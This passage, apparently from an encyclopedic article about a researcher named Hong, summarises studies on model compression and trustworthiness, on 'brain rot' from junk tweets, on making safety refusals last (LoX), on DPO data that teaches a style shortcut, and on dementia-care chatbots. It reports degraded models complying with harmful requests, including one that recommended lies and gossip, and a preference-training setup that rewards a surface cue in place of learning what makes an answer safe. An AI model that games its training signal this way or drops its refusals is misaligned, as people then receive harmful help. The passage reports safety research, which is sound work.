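Those findings concerned models from 2023. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, using a different benchmark, TrustLLM, to score them on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness.

Later results also favored quantization over pruning. Pruning Gemma 1.1 7B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT reduced its average score from 64.0 to 53.9, while quantizing Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits changed its average by less than half a point.

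When the team pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, its average score fell by only about 4 points, but some individual scores changed much more. Fairness doubled from 36.0 to 72.0, while ethics fell by 22 points and robustness by 24. Lin and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so it is hard to tell whether the model had actually become fairer.

This time GPTQ ranked above AWQ at 4 bits, with a higher average on five of six models. At 3 bits, GPTQ lost only 1.6 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and almost nothing on the 3B version, so the 2024 collapse was not inevitable with GPTQ at 3 bits. But Lin and colleagues didn't test toxicity, where GPTQ had done worst, or AWQ at 3 bits. They also took all their calibration text from one dataset and gave a single score for each model, so sensitivity to calibration data remains untested on these newer models.

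The large gain in ethics didn't reappear. The biggest increase at 4 bits was 3.6 points, although most of these models already scored high, so they had less room to improve. Fairness rose substantially for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 43.3 to 59.5 with GPTQ and 56.5 with AWQ.

Lin and colleagues also recommend compressing a larger model instead of training a small one. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged about 63 or 64 at 4 bits, compared with 45 to 52 for four models with fewer than a billion weights. But the advice doesn't hold at every size, since the uncompressed 7B version of Qwen2.5 averaged 55.2, well below the 64.9 of the 1.5B version, mainly because it did much worse on fairness. This fits the 2024 finding that smaller models can be fairer.

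The 2024 study had found that quantized models usually protected their training data as well as the originals did. Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, got a more favourable result for models that write code. Quantizing to 8 bits made it harder to tell which code had been in the training data, with little loss of performance. Quantizing to 4 bits also reduced this risk, but performance fell by about 3% on average in their first tests. They didn't test whether models repeat personal details from a conversation, a kind of leak that AWQ had increased by about 10% at low bit levels in the 2024 study.

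The gains in ethics and fairness from quantization don't extend to compression in general. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) studied low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with two smaller ones. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million weights, while a 1,000 by 100 table and a 100 by 1,000 table have 200,000 in total. Compressing Llama 2 13B this way made it leak less of its training data but usually reveal more personal details from the conversation. Its accuracy on ethics questions fell by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples, and two of the three methods made it noticeably less fair.

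Developers can also save computing power by shortening the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) reports that this usually worsens at least one aspect of trustworthiness, and that the aspect varies with the model and the method. However, one method left Qwen3 8B close to its original scores on all three aspects tested.

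## Later research: training data, safety and cognitive health

By 2025 Hong was studying how ordinary training data can damage a language model, even when the data contain no private records and nobody has tampered with them. He also continued his work on dementia and planned to combine the two interests in his new laboratory.

### The "brain rot" experiment

"Brain rot", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2024, refers to the mental decline that people are said to suffer from too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such content does lasting harm to language models. Zhangyang Wang had the original idea. Shuo Xing of Texas A&M University and Hong were joint lead authors and designed the experiments together, and Hong analysed most of the results and wrote the manuscript. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling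 (COLM) accepted the paper, according to Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026). The revised version replaces the exclamation mark at the end of the original title with a subtitle, *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X*.

The team took a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first definition is based only on length and popularity. Junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts have more than 100 tokens and none of those interactions.

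For the second definition, which is based on quality, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the posts as junk or high-quality. Junk included clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays, and the high-quality posts served as the control. The model's labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Every junk or control set had about 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text couldn't explain a difference in results.

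The researchers trained four models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. They first continued each model's pre-training on the tweets, training it to predict the next token. This continual pre-training makes a model worse at following instructions, so they then instruction-tuned the models on 5,000 examples. They gave the original models the same instruction tuning.

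The table gives results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. RULER tests whether the model can find information in a long text. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and GPT-4o rates how dangerous the model's answers are. The team also trained the model on C4, a standard collection of web text, and on tweets chosen at random.

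| Text used for continual pre-training | ARC-Challenge (higher is better) | RULER (higher is better) | AdvBench risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Junk did the most damage on all three tests. As an example of the change in safety, Texas A&M Stories reports that before the training, one model declined to explain how to tarnish somebody's reputation. After training on junk alone, it recommended lies and gossip.

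But training on the control tweets also lowered the model's ARC-Challenge score by about 5 points and raised its AdvBench risk by almost 7, so only the rest of the decline can be due to junk. The measured effect of junk also depends on the comparison. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on junk scored 14.9 points below the one trained on control tweets but only 9.4 below the one trained on C4, which is probably closer to what a developer would use instead. The control tweets are unusual, since only about 1% of posts are that long.

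The effects were smaller under the second definition. The ARC-Challenge score was 67.7 with junk and 76.6 with high-quality tweets, and replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality tweets removed the difference. AdvBench risk was almost the same for both, at 84.4 and 83.8, so training on tweets at all affected safety far more than how well the tweets were written.

### Length, model size and human terms

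To check whether short posts simply teach a model to write short answers, Xing and colleagues also selected junk by length alone and by popularity alone, each with its own control. Short posts lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.0 points and popular posts by 16.6. Short posts had the larger effect on safety, raising AdvBench risk by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popular posts. Length therefore explains much of the effect, especially on safety, but not the whole decline in reasoning.

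The model isn't given the number of likes a post received, so popularity can affect it only through the text of popular posts. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, and they referred more often to the writer. They were also less repetitive, which rules out duplicated text as the cause. The researchers say the differences in tone might explain the effect, but they haven't tested this, and they can't separate the effects of particular kinds of content, such as misinformation.

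Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models, so the table shows something close to the worst case. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B trained on junk scored 4.5 points below its control, and Qwen3 4B scored 3.9 points below. The team also trained Llama 3 70B on junk. Its score on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7, about as much as the 8B model's. This test had no control group, so some of the loss may have come from the extra training itself. These results do not show how a much larger or newer model would respond.

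The size of the effect also depends on the training settings. When the team cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth of its earlier value, Llama 3 8B scored 87.6 on RULER after junk training and 91.9 after control training. The gap shrank from 19 points to about 4, although the model also learned less from the tweets.

All the junk came from Twitter, which the researchers chose because it publishes engagement figures and its posts are short. They say that other sites, such as Reddit with its longer discussions, could have different effects. Their experiments also don't show what happens when a developer trains a model from scratch on a huge mixture containing a small amount of junk.

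Another objection is that the paper's terms "lesion", "healing" and "cognitive decline" suggest an illness, while the measurements are test scores and counts of missing reasoning steps. The personality results are the clearest example. They come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test about what the model would do in everyday situations. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after control training and 75.7 after junk training. Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed at about 1 or below throughout. A score that jumps after training on harmless tweets in one model and hardly moves in another is weak evidence of anything like a human personality, although Xing and colleagues argue that choices in concrete situations are better evidence than a model's description of itself.

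### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

The main change in the model's reasoning was what the paper calls thought-skipping. For example, when asked which of several elements is lightest, the model may plan to list the candidates and compare their weights, but then name two and answer without comparing them. It may also reason without a plan, or answer without any reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini classified Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. Llama gave no reasoning in 75% of them after training on short, popular posts, compared with 30% after training on posts that were merely short. The first figure is 84% in the paper's main analysis, so the exact share is uncertain, but the difference is large either way.

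A reminder might have restored the junk-trained model's performance if it had only lost the habit of writing out its reasoning, so the team first had it criticise and revise its own answers. It skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes overall. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected facts and logic, so the improvement didn't come entirely from the model.

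More training helped only partly. The researchers increased the instruction tuning to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best results were still worse than the original model's, by 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge, 9 points on RULER and 17.4 points on AdvBench. Further pre-training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less.

This is evidence that the damage is hard to undo with a small amount of further training, but not that it is permanent. C4 had lowered the scores of an undamaged model, so it was a poor choice for repairing a damaged one. A developer could use far more data, or examples chosen to teach careful reasoning. The paper claims only that the damage persists at the scales it tested.

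### Making refusals last

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and follow stated norms. Later training can undo it even when nobody intends to, as the rise in AdvBench risk after harmless training shows. Hong was the last author, usually the supervisor's position, on two alignment papers at COLM in 2025.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthened alignment without any further training. They subtracted a model's weights before alignment from its weights afterwards, and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break the difference into simple patterns of change, ordered by size. In their main model, Llama 2 7B, the six largest patterns in each table of weights were enough to reproduce nearly all the refusals. LoX makes these patterns stronger:

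W = W₀ + ΔW + α · P(ΔW).

W₀ represents the weights before alignment, ΔW is the change that alignment made, P keeps only the largest patterns in that change, and α sets how much to add. The team used an α of 1.25, so if the six patterns had raised a weight by 0.02, LoX would raise it by another 0.025. This moves the model further from the point where it stops refusing, so later training has to change it more before it becomes unsafe.

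When the team fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, it then complied with 52% of harmful requests. With LoX, it complied with 7%, and its answers to ordinary questions were no less helpful. The method helped some other models much less. For a version of Llama 2 with about a third as much alignment data, LoX raised one attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. LoX also requires the weights from before alignment, which a model's developer has but most users don't.

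The second paper, *More is Less* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), is about the data for alignment itself. Developers often show a model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss for each pair is

−log s(β · (a − b)),

where a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, b is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and s is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss approaches zero as a pulls ahead of b. Nothing in the formula requires the model to do this by learning what makes an answer safe.

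When the preferred answers come from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and the rejected ones come from the model in training, the two sets differ in style, and a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. The loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the model was learning to recognise the style.

After this training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 56% of harmful requests, compared with 16% when both answers in each pair were its own and a separate scoring model had chosen which was better. These two cases differ in both the source of the answers and how they were chosen, but when the same kind of scoring model chose from the answers of eleven models, the rate was still 30%. Using only a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models in the study. The choice of data made almost no difference on general knowledge and reasoning tests, much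 as the effects of compression had not shown up in benign scores.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the misleading cue. They made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, removed odd formatting, and matched how relevant the answers were, but none of these changes made the model much safer.

### Conversation as dementia care

In *A-CONECT*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also designed a chatbot for older people with mild cognitive impairment, roughly 10% to 15% of whom develop dementia each year. Social isolation increases the risk, and a clinical trial called I-CONECT had found that frequent video chats with trained interviewers could slow cognitive decline in isolated older adults. Interviewers are expensive, so the team tried to automate the interviewer's role.

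The chatbot follows the trial's protocol. It greets the user, asks for a name, and offers three of the trial's 150 themes as topics, with pictures. Its instructions are to speak little, ask about past events and help users put their memories in order. The user starts it in a web browser with one button and talks to it aloud. At prices from February 2024, the team estimated that eight hours of conversation would cost about $44, compared with $192 for a human.

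For the main tests, the researchers built "digital twins" of nine patients from the trial. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten of each patient's conversations to imitate the patient's way of speaking, such as a preference for short words. Each twin then had 20 conversations with the chatbot, which also ran on GPT-3.5, and 20 with the same model without the special instructions.

With the chatbot, the twins talked about past experiences in 42% of their turns, up from 27%. They also said 0.70 words for every word from the chatbot, up from 0.43, though the chatbot still talked more. Their speech didn't become more fluent. The figures for past experiences are doubtful because GPT-4 did the counting, and it was right only 63% of the time on a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

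These tests show that the instructions change the conversation in roughly the intended direction. They can't show whether real patients would enjoy the conversations or keep coming back, or whether the chatbot would slow their decline. I-CONECT's participants talked with human interviewers, and part of the benefit may have come from human company. Hong and colleagues leave a comparison between chatbots and human interviewers to future clinical trials.

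The twins also raise a privacy problem. The team removed names and other identifiers from the transcripts before fine-tuning, but *LLM-PBE* showed that this gives weaker protection than differential privacy.

In a later project, *GuideLLM*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including Hong, built a chatbot that interviews people about their lives and writes their autobiographies. Forty-five people tried it alongside other models and consistently rated it highest. Hong's website describes it as a chatbot for reminiscence therapy, which uses memories to support well-being, but the study evaluated the interviews and autobiographies and didn't measure health.

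*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Hong also co-wrote, tests whether models can detect false medical answers. On the hardest cases, the best model scored 0.625 out of 1. Developers of chatbots for patients therefore can't rely on a second model to catch every mistake.

In Boston, he came closer to the clinical side of this research by joining the hospital and medical school where Hiroko Dodge works. Dodge is the first author of I-CONECT's main results and a co-author of *A-CONECT*.

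### The CoSTA laboratory and public statements

Hong's group at the National University of Singapore is called the Cognitive Science & Trustworthy AI (CoSTA) Lab. It is looking for students with a background in neuroscience or psychology as well as in machine learning.

The first aim, the cognitive science of AI, is to use psychology and neuroscience to find out how AI systems work and where they are vulnerable. The brain rot study takes this approach and also illustrates its main risk, which is that a term from human psychology may suggest more than the tests measured. The second aim, AI for cognitive health, covers the diagnosis and treatment of dementia, and digital twins of patients.

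The laboratory's third aim is AI safety, by which it means measuring and reducing risks. Hong's two examples are attacks on privacy in networks of AI agents, and agents that follow written rules in settings where security matters. His recent work also includes unlearning, which means removing unwanted knowledge from a trained model. In a 2026 paper, Yang, Zhong and colleagues, including Hong, measured how confident a model was in such knowledge and used the result to control how strongly each training step erased it. This reduced the amount of other data needed to preserve the model's general knowledge.

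Hong's best-known public comments are about brain rot. "We live in an age where information grows faster than attention spans," he told WIRED in *AI Models Get Brain Rot, Too* (2025), adding that much of this information is designed to attract clicks. WIRED described him as a graduate student at the time of the study, but he was a postdoctoral fellow. In an October 2025 post on X, which thetimes.gr (2025) reproduced, he described the continual pre-training as a simulation of how people browse. The comparison is loose, because people choose what to read and can stop, while the researchers chose every post and trained each model on the whole set three times.
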